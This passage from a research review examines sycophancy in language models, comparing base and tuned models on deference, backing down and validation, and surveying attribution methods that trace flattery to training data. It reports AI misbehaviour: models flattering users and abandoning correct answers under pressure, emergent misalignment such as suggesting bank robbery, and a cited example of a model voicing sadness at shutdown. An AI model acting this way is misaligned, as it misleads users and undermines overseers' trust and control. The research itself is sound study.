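Real models behaved similarly. Tuning multiplied the lead of a model's top answer over the runner-up by about two to twenty, usually with only a small gain in accuracy. Tuned models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when a claim came with the question, although the claim pushed them no less strongly.

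The researchers also varied who made the claim and how. They picked ten comparisons, such as whether a professor moves the model more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and tested each on five lineages with four sets of questions. In 196 of the 200 cases, the comparison came out the same way before and after tuning. Both before and after tuning, a professor who "said" the answer was B generally moved the models more than one who "insisted" on it, perhaps because writers tend to use "insisted" when somebody disagrees.

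But the figure of 196 counts only the direction of each comparison. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" does not claim that B is correct, yet it shifted models toward B at least half as much as the professor's statement did, and at most as much. In base models, a claim from a professor or the user added about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention, which multiplies the odds of the named answer by about 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four units, which multiplies the odds by between 7 and 55. In the models built on Llama 3.1, the effect was about the same after tuning as before. So base models defer to claims, but some developers' tuning made the deference several times stronger.

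When a passage says that a professor gave the answer as B, the answer usually is B. Base models could learn this from textbooks and quizzes, which would explain the deference they show without flattery.

### Giving way in conversation

Yao and colleagues got a different result when they let the model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or an alternative answer. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by how certain the model was, so that they could compare models at similar levels of certainty.

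On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the base models mostly kept their answers after an objection. With each model's answers ranked from loosest to firmest and split into fifths, the base models dropped 20 percent or fewer in every fifth except Qwen2.5's two loosest, and almost none in the firmest. Most of the released models dropped more than half of their loosest answers, and they still dropped between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest. This comparison covers only three base models, because OLMo-2's stopped answering with a letter after the objection. The base models also dropped their answers more often on another dataset, whose questions had only two options.

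The models already tended to give way after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the Tülu 3 lineage, the rate of giving way was highest after SFT and fell with DPO, while in OLMo-2 it rose at every stage. Blank and colleagues similarly found that preference tuning made OLMo 3 much more likely to give way and Tülu 3 slightly less likely. The effect of preference tuning evidently depends on how the developer does it.

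Models gave in far more often when the user named an alternative than when the user only objected. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", tuned models switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came with the original question. How sure they had been made little difference for most of them. OLMo-2 gave up all the answers it was surest of, at every stage of tuning. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's reply as evidence would give up an answer less readily when it was surer of it. The released version of Qwen2.5 did show this pattern, and it resisted the user on its surest answers more than its base model did.

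### Flattery at each stage of training

Multiple-choice questions leave no room for praise or reassurance. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) also tested written replies. They followed three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) through training, using three benchmarks. Their social score averages four ELEPHANT measures of validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. The opinion score uses the biographies from Perez and colleagues, so 50 percent is neutral. The rebuttal score, from SycEval, is the share of right answers to mathematical or medical questions that become wrong after an AI-written message argues for a wrong answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

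| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
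| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Social sycophancy rises sharply by the end of SFT and then changes little. Base models already agree with users' opinions well over half the time, and later training raises this further, though at different stages in different models. SmolLM3's agreement score had reached 96.1 percent after a reasoning midtraining stage, before SFT began. OLMo 3's largest increase came in the final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which is surprising because such rewards don't directly encourage agreement.

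Validation is the part of the social score closest to praise. The next table gives the percentage of replies that validated the user on ELEPHANT's ordinary requests for advice. It shows two figures for each base model because many base-model replies were gibberish or ignored the question.

| Model | Base, all replies | Base, coherent replies | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
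| SmolLM3 | 22.0 | 36.9 | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 26.4 | 47.1 | 83.9 | 89.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 29.9 | 43.9 | 64.9 | 61.2 |

The same AI judge labeled 19.3 percent of replies written by people as validating. Base models therefore validate users only a little more often than people do when all replies are counted, and about twice as often when only coherent replies are counted. By either measure, the tuned models validate users far more often than base models or people do. The contrast is even clearer on forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Counting all replies, base models validated those posters 5 to 10 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 7 percent, but the SFT models did so 56 to 74 percent of the time.

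The tendency to accept the user's framing follows another pattern, and most of it exists before any assistant training. On the advice questions, base models accepted the framing in 80 to 86 percent of replies, people in 63 percent, and SFT models in 90 to 96 percent. Text usually carries on from whatever came before it, so a model trained to continue text is unlikely to question a premise.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning plays a secondary role, because on every test the SFT model already had at least 92 percent of its score after preference tuning. This comparison can hide real changes when scores are already high. OLMo 3's validation rate rose from 83.9 to 89.5 percent during preference tuning, so the share of replies without validation fell by about a third. On the forum posts, its validation rate rose by 13.6 points and its acceptance of the poster's framing fell by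 17.2 points, but the average included only the rise in validation.

The results also don't rule out human preferences as a cause. Other companies' assistants wrote many of the sample answers used for SFT, and those assistants had already been through preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters' influence could have entered that way. We can see from the scores at which stage a particular model became more validating, but not where the habit first arose.

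For the same reason, the low starting rate of validation doesn't rule out the pretraining explanation. SFT might be selecting a reassuring character that the model learned from its corpus. But the results count against a simpler version, in which a base model is trained on so much affirming text that it validates everyone before any assistant training.

### Why the studies disagree

Three other studies from 2026 seem to conflict with these results or with one another. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions that contain misleading cues. Llama 3.1's base model switched from a right answer to the one the cue suggested on 11 questions, compared with about 5,950 for the tuned version. For Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo-2, the base model's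 count was between 1 and 4 percent of the tuned model's. The researchers conclude that tuning largely creates this weakness.

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) found nearly the opposite. They tested 56 models, ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on facts the models knew. On identical questions, base models flipped 23.3 percent of the time and instruction-tuned models 16.3 percent. As in the study by Yao and colleagues, the tuned models did better mainly because they started with larger leads. Relative to those leads, they were no harder to sway. The benefit was unreliable in small models. Tuning reduced the worst-case flip rate in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

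Part of the disagreement is about which cues the researchers used. Only one of the seven cues in the study by Gupta and colleagues was a user suggesting an answer. Others included a made-up earlier reply in which the model had supposedly chosen the wrong option, and worked examples with wrong answers, which can mislead a model without it flattering anyone. Gupta and colleagues also compared numbers of changed answers, not rates. A base model that answered few questions correctly in their format would have had few right answers to lose, even if the cues swayed it easily.

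Their second piece of evidence doesn't have that problem. They checked whether a base model's activations differed between questions where its tuned version had yielded to a cue and questions where it hadn't. After adjusting for question difficulty, they found hardly any difference for most cues. The main exception was the user's suggested answer, the cue closest to sycophancy. This fits the finding by Yao and colleagues that a user's claim has some influence on base models and that tuning often increases it.

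In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) traced models' tendency to back down to a small set of components in the middle layers that respond strongly when a user expresses doubt. According to Yao and colleagues, they also found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped their answers about half the time when a user objected without giving a reason, far more often than the larger base models in the later study. Some of the difference may be because smaller models tend to hold their answers less firmly.

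Several of these studies tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tülu 3 starts from. Its results depend a lot on the choice of test.

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B base | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue in the prompt | 11 answers changed (tuned version: about 5,950) | Gupta and colleagues |
| Bare objection | 20 percent or fewer of right answers dropped in each fifth | Yao and colleagues |
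| Reply naming another answer | About half of right answers dropped | Yao and colleagues |
| Rebuttals arguing for a wrong answer | 59 percent of right answers lost | Yang and colleagues |
| User states an opinion | 72 percent agreement (50 is neutral) | Yang and colleagues |
| Request for advice | 30 percent validation (people: 19) | Yang and colleagues |

Base models don't look sycophantic in the top two rows, but they do in the next three. The rows that involve giving way follow a rough pattern, in which the base model usually keeps its answer when the user merely doubts it but drops it more often when the user supplies a different one. Rebuttals in SycEval always supply an answer, and many add an invented expert opinion or citation. This probably explains why base models did worse than SFT models on that benchmark but better when Yao and colleagues simply objected.

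### The trouble with testing base models

A base model hasn't been tuned to answer the user, so it may repeat itself, invent further questions, or carry on the user's side of the conversation. When Yang and colleagues kept only the ELEPHANT replies that were coherent and addressed the user's situation, between 15 and 48 percent of the base models' replies remained, depending on the model and the questions. Including gibberish makes base models look less sycophantic than they are when they write coherently, because gibberish rarely validates anyone. But removing it leaves an unusual minority of replies, and a reply that engages with someone's situation may also be more likely to mention their feelings.

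The base models' scores on ELEPHANT's test of moral sycophancy don't measure sycophancy, because each model gave almost the same verdict regardless of the conflict. OLMo 3's base model cleared both parties of blame in 98.6 percent of conflicts, and SmolLM3's did so in 0.1 percent.

The format of the prompt affects the results too. To test rebuttals on base models, Yang and colleagues wrote out the question, the model's answer and the user's objection, and ended the prompt with "Revised Answer:". In most documents, an answer after that heading would differ from the one before it. A base model could therefore change its answer because the heading implies a correction, without giving any weight to the user. Yao and colleagues found that putting base models into a chat format made little difference overall. But when they labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", OLMo-2's base model switched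 from giving more weight to the user to giving more weight to a professor.

The choice of format matters even more for flattery. Yang and colleagues gave base models the advice questions in a question-and-answer format, like that of a help site. The same model might praise the user much more if the text looked like a letter to a life coach, so no single prompt can show how often a base model flatters people. Prompts that resemble an ordinary conversation with an assistant would be better for predicting an assistant's behaviour, but they may also lead the model to imitate existing chatbots.

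This problem is growing because web text collected since late 2022 contains a great deal of chatbot output. A base model that flatters users may have learned to do so from the output of an assistant that learned it from human ratings. On the questions about language research, the three newer base models sided with the user 67 to 78 percent of the time, while OpenAI's older ones stayed near 54 percent. Chatbot text in the newer corpora could explain the difference, but so could the method, since Yang and colleagues had the models write freely and discarded replies that took no clear side. Chatbot text can't explain every case of sycophancy in base models, because Perez and colleagues found it before ChatGPT existed.

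Qwen2.5's base model was the exception in the study by Gupta and colleagues, with about 5,580 changed answers compared with 3,680 for the tuned version. Its developers had used older tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. The comparison doesn't prove that this caused the difference, but it is a good reason not to assume that every base model is free of assistant training.

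Most of these models are also small. The ones Yang and colleagues tested have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues used models with up to 72 billion parameters to repeat the part of their study in which a claim comes with the question, and the main pattern held. Larger base models were only slightly firmer than smaller ones, and tuning still made models much firmer. Nobody has published a similar stage-by-stage comparison of written flattery in models that large.

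The use of AI judges adds uncertainty, with GPT-4o classifying replies as validating or not and a smaller version of it classifying them as coherent or not. These judges might detect reassurance more readily in an assistant's polished prose than in a base model's rambling text, which would exaggerate the difference between the two. The error would have to be very large to explain the jump in validation after SFT, but it could easily affect the smaller gap between base models and people.

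### Inflated praise remains unmeasured

None of these tests measures whether a model exaggerates the user's importance, and ELEPHANT also counts ordinary reassurance as validation. A base model that validates users in 30 percent of replies could therefore exaggerate the user's importance in 5 percent of those replies or in none.

Some of Yang and colleagues' prompts come closer. In one, a user claims that their handwriting shows they are a genius, and in another, someone expects a terrible wedding toast to be a great success. But they used these prompts only to test steering on finished assistants, and their judge gave each reply a single score for overall sycophancy.

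How often a model writes grandiose replies before tuning affects what reinforcement learning can do later, and the existing replies could give a rough upper limit. OLMo 3's base model wrote about 1,090 coherent replies to the advice questions. If a researcher reread them and found no grandiose ones, the true rate on questions like these would probably be below 3 in 1,090, or about 0.3 percent. At that limit, eight attempts per prompt would still produce a grandiose reply for about one prompt in 45, so reinforcement learning could have examples of the style to reward. Ruling out a rate of 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 coherent replies, and the questions would need to include more people with ideas to show off, like the baker.

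## Tracing flattery back to training documents

Comparing a model's training stages can show when it became more flattering, but not which texts were responsible. Data attribution methods are used to score individual training examples by how much they contributed to a behaviour. The simplest methods look for shared wording, while the most ambitious estimate how a model would have turned out if a document had been missing from its corpus. Researchers have applied data attribution to agreement with users, refusals and villainous personas, but apparently not yet to grandiose praise.

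### Matching the wording

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, released a tool named OLMoTrace in 2025. It takes an answer from one of these models and finds the longest stretches of text that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches least likely to match by chance and lets the user open the documents that contain them. The search covers both pretraining text and examples from later training.

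Suppose an OLMo model had praised the baker as "once-in-a-generation". The phrase would match many pages about footballers, comets and politicians, and the tool couldn't show which of them had influenced the reply. A long, unusual match would be much better evidence. If a whole sentence of the reply appeared on only one seminar's sales page, the model would very probably have memorised it from there.

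Praise made of common words leaves no such trace. A model could also learn to overpraise people's plans from pages that share no distinctive phrase with its answer, so an unsuccessful search wouldn't rule out the self-help books as a source. Text matching may be more useful for comparing training stages. If a phrase appeared in hundreds of the sample answers used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but on only a few web pages, the sample answers would be the more likely source.

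### Estimating the effect of a missing document

Influence functions don't depend on shared wording. They estimate how a model's probability of giving a chosen answer would change if one piece of text had counted for slightly more or less in training. The influence of a piece of text z is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the full list of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
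- f(θ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the chosen answer. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how quickly f would rise as each parameter increased.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on z, which is larger the worse the model predicts that text. Its gradient is ∇L(z, θ).
- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
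- The raised ᵀ means that the two lists on either side of H⁻¹ combine into a single number.

Giving z a little extra weight, ε, moves the best parameters by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). The inverse Hessian makes this movement larger in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions on the rest of the corpus. Multiplying the movement by ∇f(θ) then shows how much it raises or lowers the probability of the answer. If the corpus consists of N pieces of equal length, removing z is equivalent to setting ε to −1/N, so f changes by about −I(z)/N. Removing a piece with an influence of 50 from a corpus of 100 million pieces would therefore change f by only about 0.0000005.

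The choice of answer matters a good deal. If f were the probability of the whole reply to the baker, pages about bread and text messages would score highly because they make any reply on those subjects more likely. A researcher interested in grandiosity should use the difference between two log-probabilities:

f(θ) = log p(grandiose reply) − log p(plain reply)

Text that makes both replies more likely by the same factor then has no influence.

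Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a large model. With 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes three kinds of shortcut. Researchers can approximate H, compress the gradients into much shorter lists, or follow training and estimate how each example changed the model along the way. The formula also assumes that the change in the corpus is small and that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers normally stop training large models well before that point.

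*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), is the best-known application to large models. They treated each layer separately and approximated its part of H with much smaller tables, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, an AI assistant said it was sad about being shut down and wanted to keep serving the user. For a model with 810 million parameters, the texts that most influenced this answer merely shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", while for the largest model, the most influential texts had related themes, such as survival and machines with human emotions.

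This suggests that a large model's answer can draw on stories it doesn't quote, as the inheritance view of flattery predicts. But Grosse and colleagues studied base models, so they couldn't measure what assistant training contributed. To save computation, they limited some searches to text that shared distinctive words with the answer, which would miss documents related only by theme. They also found that influence fell to nearly zero when they reversed the order of the key phrases, so the models' generalisation was less flexible than the thematic matches might suggest.

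Attribution methods usually average the loss over a whole document, so one motivational paragraph in a long blog post may barely affect the post's score. The more recent *Elucidating the Design Space* instead scores each token and combines only the highest scores, which improves attribution. It also reports that redundant documents and misleading near-matches make attribution less accurate. Redundancy would be a serious problem for tracing flattery, because thrillers, award speeches and seminar pages could all teach a model the same inflated praise.

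A text's measured influence can also depend on when in pretraining it is measured. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that text about science, technology, engineering and mathematics became more important later in pretraining, relative to other text. Self-help presumably belongs mostly with the other text, though the paper didn't measure flattery. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a sycophancy direction very early in pretraining, so scores taken only at the end of training might underestimate the influence of the texts that helped to form it.

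### Adding up influence by genre

A list of the ten most influential documents can't settle whether a genre matters. The pretraining hypothesis is about removing a whole genre, so the relevant figure is the sum of the influences of all its documents. If genre A makes up a share s of the corpus and its pieces have an average influence of Ī, removing it changes f by about

−s × Ī

The figures in this table are invented.

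| Genre | Share of tokens | Average influence | Share × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-help | 0.5% | 8 | 0.04 |
| Forums | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The average self-help page has 20 times the influence of the average forum page, so self-help would probably dominate a list of the most influential documents. But forums contribute twice as much in total, because they have 40 times as many pages. If f compares a grandiose reply with a plain one, removing self-help would lower the odds of the grandiose reply by about 4 percent, and removing forums would lower them by about 8 percent. A developer might still prefer to remove self-help, because that would give half the benefit while deleting only one-fortieth as much text.

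These totals are rough because the formula describes small changes, and removing a fifth of a corpus isn't small. They also depend on what replaces the removed text. If the developer replaced the self-help text with forum pages, the change in f would be −0.005 × (8 − 0.4), or −0.038. And if either of two genres is enough to teach a style, removing one may have little effect, while removing both could have a much larger effect than the separate estimates suggest.

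Grosse and colleagues found that a small number of texts had much more influence than the rest, so a random sample can give a poor estimate of a genre's average. Suppose that one self-help page in a thousand has an influence of 8,000 and the others have none. The average is 8, but about two-thirds of random samples of 400 pages would contain none of the influential ones, and a researcher using one of those samples would conclude that self-help had no effect.

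Labelling errors affect the average influence per page more than the total influence. In the earlier example, where the genre made up 0.5 percent of documents, only 19 percent of the pages the classifier flagged belonged to that genre. If the genre were self-help and the wrongly flagged pages had the same average influence as forum pages, the average over all flagged pages would drop from 8 to about 1.9. The estimated total would rise only from 0.040 to 0.046, because the extra pages have little influence. If the wrongly flagged pages were influential pep talks and graduation speeches, the estimated total would be much too high.

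Even a correct total describes only the existing corpus. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. A developer could learn from the total that recruitment pitches had made an assistant more grandiose, but not how much more grandiose another billion tokens of them would make it.

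### Scoring text by an internal direction

A cheaper method is to measure how strongly a text activates a direction for sycophancy inside the model. Yang and colleagues, whose comparison of training stages found that validation rose sharply during SFT, also scored samples of the training data in this way. They found the direction using 450 of the short biographies that measure agreement with a user's opinions. For each one, they recorded the model's activations at the letter of the answer that agreed with the user and at the letter of the answer that disagreed, then averaged the differences. The score of a text x is

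s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v̂

Here ā(x) is the model's average activation over the text, μ is the average over all the scored training data for that model, and v̂ is the sycophancy direction scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how far the text lies along that direction, relative to μ. A text that scores zero is average for the sampled data and may still be sycophantic.

The table gives the average score for each type of training data, using the finished version of each model to do the scoring. For preference data, the average covers only the preferred answers.

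| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | SFT | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −0.069 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| OLMo 3 | −0.077 | −0.021 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Tülu 3 | −0.034 | (none scored) | 0.014 | 0.001 |

Pretraining text scored lowest in all three families, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The pretraining corpus behind Tülu 3 is not public, so its pretraining score comes from similar public text.

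These results are very weak evidence about self-help, although they seem to count against the pretraining explanation. Yang and colleagues scored pretraining text in only three or four broad components per family, such as general web pages and mathematics. For OLMo 3, they scored 1,000 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. If 0.5 percent of those pages were self-help, the sample contained about five. If those five had averaged 0.2 instead of the component's average of −0.081, the component's average would have risen by only 0.0014, well within its margin of error. None of the 1,000 pages scored in the top 2.5 percent of all the sampled data, so the sample probably contained no page that was extremely sycophantic throughout by this measure.

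Averaging over a whole page can also hide a flattering passage. Suppose a 1,000-token blog post ends with 50 tokens of lavish praise that score 0.9, and everything else scores −0.08. The whole post scores about −0.03, below the average for all the training data. A chatbot reply containing only those 50 tokens would score 0.9. Yang and colleagues also cut each text after 1,024 tokens, so they may have missed the end of a long sales letter, where the writer usually presses the reader to sign up.

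Surprisingly, the highest-scoring dataset in OLMo 3 consists of arithmetic problems about invented people. In a typical example, a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the answer works out the averages. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring datasets often mention named people and use words such as "glad" and "fun". The biographies used to derive the direction also describe individual people, so the score may partly measure whether a text resembles a short description of someone.

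Another of their checks suggests that the scores partly reflect who wrote a text. They took Reddit posts and presented the replies as if an assistant had written them. The replies that Reddit users preferred averaged between −0.114 and −0.155, lower than the pretraining text in every family. Reddit users may really be less sycophantic, but Yang and colleagues warn that human writing differs in style from the model-written text in much of the later training data. That difference could explain much of the gap between pretraining and SFT.

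The direction is also an imperfect measure of flattery. Steering along it raised sycophancy scores for written replies by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3. It raised OLMo 3's score by only 0.8, although steering the other way lowered it by 11. With strong steering, the models tended to answer "Agree" even when the user's biography implied that they should disagree. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of extracting a persona vector all gave usable directions but captured different facets of the trait. A direction based on examples of lavish praise might therefore rank the same documents differently from one based on political and philosophical opinions.

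Rankings can also depend on which copy of the model scores the datasets. In OLMo 3, the base and finished models ranked the datasets similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. In Tülu 3, the correlation was 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. Pretraining text scored lower than later data with either copy, so that difference is more reliable than the ranking of individual datasets.

Yang and colleagues argue that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy overall, because the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. But these scores can't be added up like influence scores, because their zero point is the average of whichever texts the researchers sampled. A different sample could change the size or even the sign of a total. A model also learns from the contrast between the two answers in a preference pair. The preferred answers averaged 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the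 rejected ones, so preference tuning could push a model towards sycophancy even when the preferred answers score close to zero, as they do in Tülu 3.

The scores measure what a text activates in a trained model and don't show what the model learned from it. A critical essay about cults might strongly activate a direction for flattery because it quotes many flatterers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish causes.

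### Tracing features to text

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find directions without choosing a trait first. This second neural network breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm or legal language.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to study emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on a narrow subject, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

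The team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on the bad advice, steered the original model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters among the pretraining-style texts they inspected. Several of the other nine features also concerned fiction and several concerned sarcasm, but none concerned flattery.

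This suggests that a model can learn a character from pretraining text and adopt it after training on something else. It doesn't identify the documents GPT-4o learned the character from, because Wang and colleagues searched for examples in public datasets, not in the data used to train the autoencoder. Those examples show what the feature responds to, but the model might have learned the character from other material.

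*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to four open models and found features closer to grandiosity. In Llama 3.1, the feature that caused the most misalignment was labelled "Propagandistic Praise". A Gemma 2 feature called "Megalomaniacal Declarations" made the model output "One world, one people, all worshipping me". That output inflates the model's own importance, whereas the assistant's reply in the bakery example inflated the user's.

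To find related text, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top documents were mostly blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters, with villains and domination as recurring themes. Some adult advertisements also scored highly because of their urgent calls to action, which recruitment pitches also use. These findings fit the idea that fiction is a possible source of grandiose language at least as well as they fit the self-help hypothesis. However, they can't be used to estimate how much each genre contributes, because the sample drew equally from 24 topics, regardless of how common each topic is on the web.

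The team then tested whether the top documents could produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. The team also rewrote documents as answers to invented prompts, keeping the original content and tone. But models fine-tuned on these answers either stayed well behaved or became incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time.

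Vetter and colleagues got a clearer result when they had GPT-4o-mini use the documents as inspiration for new questions and answers. Gemma 3 then gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent when the inspiration came from random documents. The content of the documents mattered, but mainly after a language model had rewritten it as a conversation. The researchers suggest that the conversations may lead the model to play the assistant as a character it learned in pretraining. If flattery works the same way, a sales page might have little effect by itself, but a few hundred chatbot replies in the same spirit could bring out what the model had learned from many such pages. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they fine-tuned finished assistants and left the pretraining data unchanged.

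In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) linked features to individual training examples more directly. They fitted a simple equation that uses 75 features to predict how likely a small Llama model is to refuse a request. They then took one training step on each of 200 example conversations and measured how the equation's weights changed. Many examples altered features that had little to do with their purpose. Leaving out examples that mainly affected the wrong features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all of them.

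An equation for flattery could be useful in the same way, since Habibi and colleagues designed the method for behaviours whose internal mechanism isn't known in advance, and they name sycophancy as one. But the equation has to describe the behaviour well. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, their equation classified 69.6 percent correctly, compared with 68.0 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

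### How attribution goes wrong

Testing attribution methods fairly requires a behaviour whose cause is known. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, created one in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and released the test as BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal first showed the model ten examples that paired the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the nonsense reply "QZXBT". Early in reinforcement learning, a program then gave extra reward to some of the attempts containing "QZXBT". An accurate attribution method should rank those attempts above the others.

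Nautiyal found that ranking the attempts purely by the size of their gradients, ignoring the behaviour, worked about as well as the standard methods. Between 39 and 42 percent of the attempts ranked highest by gradient size had received the extra reward, compared with 38 to 42 percent for the standard methods and about 9 percent by chance. Gradient size beat the best standard method in two of the three training runs.

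In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt, so it learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward. The extra rewards created such differences, which made the gradients larger, so the methods had mostly identified the steps at which the model learned anything. Among those steps, no method did noticeably better than chance, partly because the researcher had stored only one combined gradient for all the attempts in a step.

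Measuring each attempt separately revealed another problem. By then the model produced "QZXBT" so readily that its most probable text was also the most likely to contain the word. As a result, the probability the model assigned to each attempt identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods did. After Nautiyal adjusted for this, the results varied between runs. In one run, a method that had seemed to work did no better than chance when the same model wrote a new batch of attempts.

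A similar problem could easily affect research on flattery. Documents might score highly because they are long, unusual or difficult to predict, and a researcher could mistake this for a connection with grandiose praise. Correcting for gradient size doesn't always work. When Habibi and colleagues tried it, their method ranked harmful and harmless examples in the opposite order to what they expected. A sensible check is to rank the documents by gradient size alone and see whether the attribution method does better.

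Nautiyal did find one signal that held in all three runs. The gradient for the word "QZXBT" pointed in a consistent direction when the comparison came from places where the model had used the word. An artificial comparison, with the word placed at the start of a reply, didn't work. For grandiose praise, this suggests it would be better to trace the words that inflate the user's importance, taken from real conversations, than to trace an entire reply. However, BehaviorTrace tests a small model with a planted habit. A researcher tracing praise to pretraining documents would have to work with far more data and a much less distinctive phrase.

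### Checking an attribution by retraining

The direct test of an attribution is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour declines. Training a second model without an equal number of randomly chosen examples shows how much of the decline comes from having less data. For a rare genre, it would also help to compare the effect of removing documents that the method ranks high with the effect of removing documents from the same genre that it ranks low. Otherwise, a decline might show only that the genre matters, not that the method can identify the influential pages.

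Nautiyal used this kind of test to confirm what caused the planted behaviour in an earlier, closely matched experiment. Removing the attempts that had earned extra reward made the model give the nonsense reply less often, by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts made no difference. This establishes that the extra rewards caused the behaviour, but it doesn't validate the attribution methods, which had trouble finding the attempts that earned them.

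An attribution method can work for one behaviour and fail for another. Xiao and Aranguri developed a method that ranks preference pairs by how closely they match the change in a model's activations. Blank and colleagues report that the developers removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and eliminated 63 percent of an unwanted behaviour in which irrelevant text led a model to comply with requests. The method outperformed both gradient-based attribution and a language model acting as judge. But when Blank and colleagues applied it to sycophancy in OLMo 3, removing twice as many pairs had little effect.

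The dataset probably had no small group of responsible examples to find, though the method may have missed one. A large random sample of the pairs had as much effect as the whole dataset. The researchers' search of the dataset also found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the model wrongly backing down. If grandiose praise is spread as thinly across pretraining text, deleting the thousand most suspicious web pages would have no effect, and that failure wouldn't rule out pretraining as a cause.

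Chance differences between training runs make small effects hard to detect. Under identical settings, Nautiyal's three main runs produced the planted reply on 100, 40 and 70 percent of test prompts. With that much variation, comparing one model trained with self-help books to one trained without them could easily give the wrong answer. Repeating a full pretraining run several times is very expensive, so researchers would have to do most of these checks on small models. The results might not carry over to large models, because Grosse and colleagues found that small models were influenced by training documents that shared phrases with their output, while a larger one was influenced by documents that shared its themes.

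## What happens when text is removed from pretraining or added to it

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains models with and without self-help, sales or cult-like text and compares how often they give grandiose praise. Researchers have changed pretraining text in other ways, sometimes with large effects. Adding text on how AI systems behave, at about 1 percent of the total, substantially changed a model's choices, and much of the change survived assistant training. But self-help books rarely mention AI, so a model would have to connect them with the assistant in some other way.

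### Removing and adding text about AI

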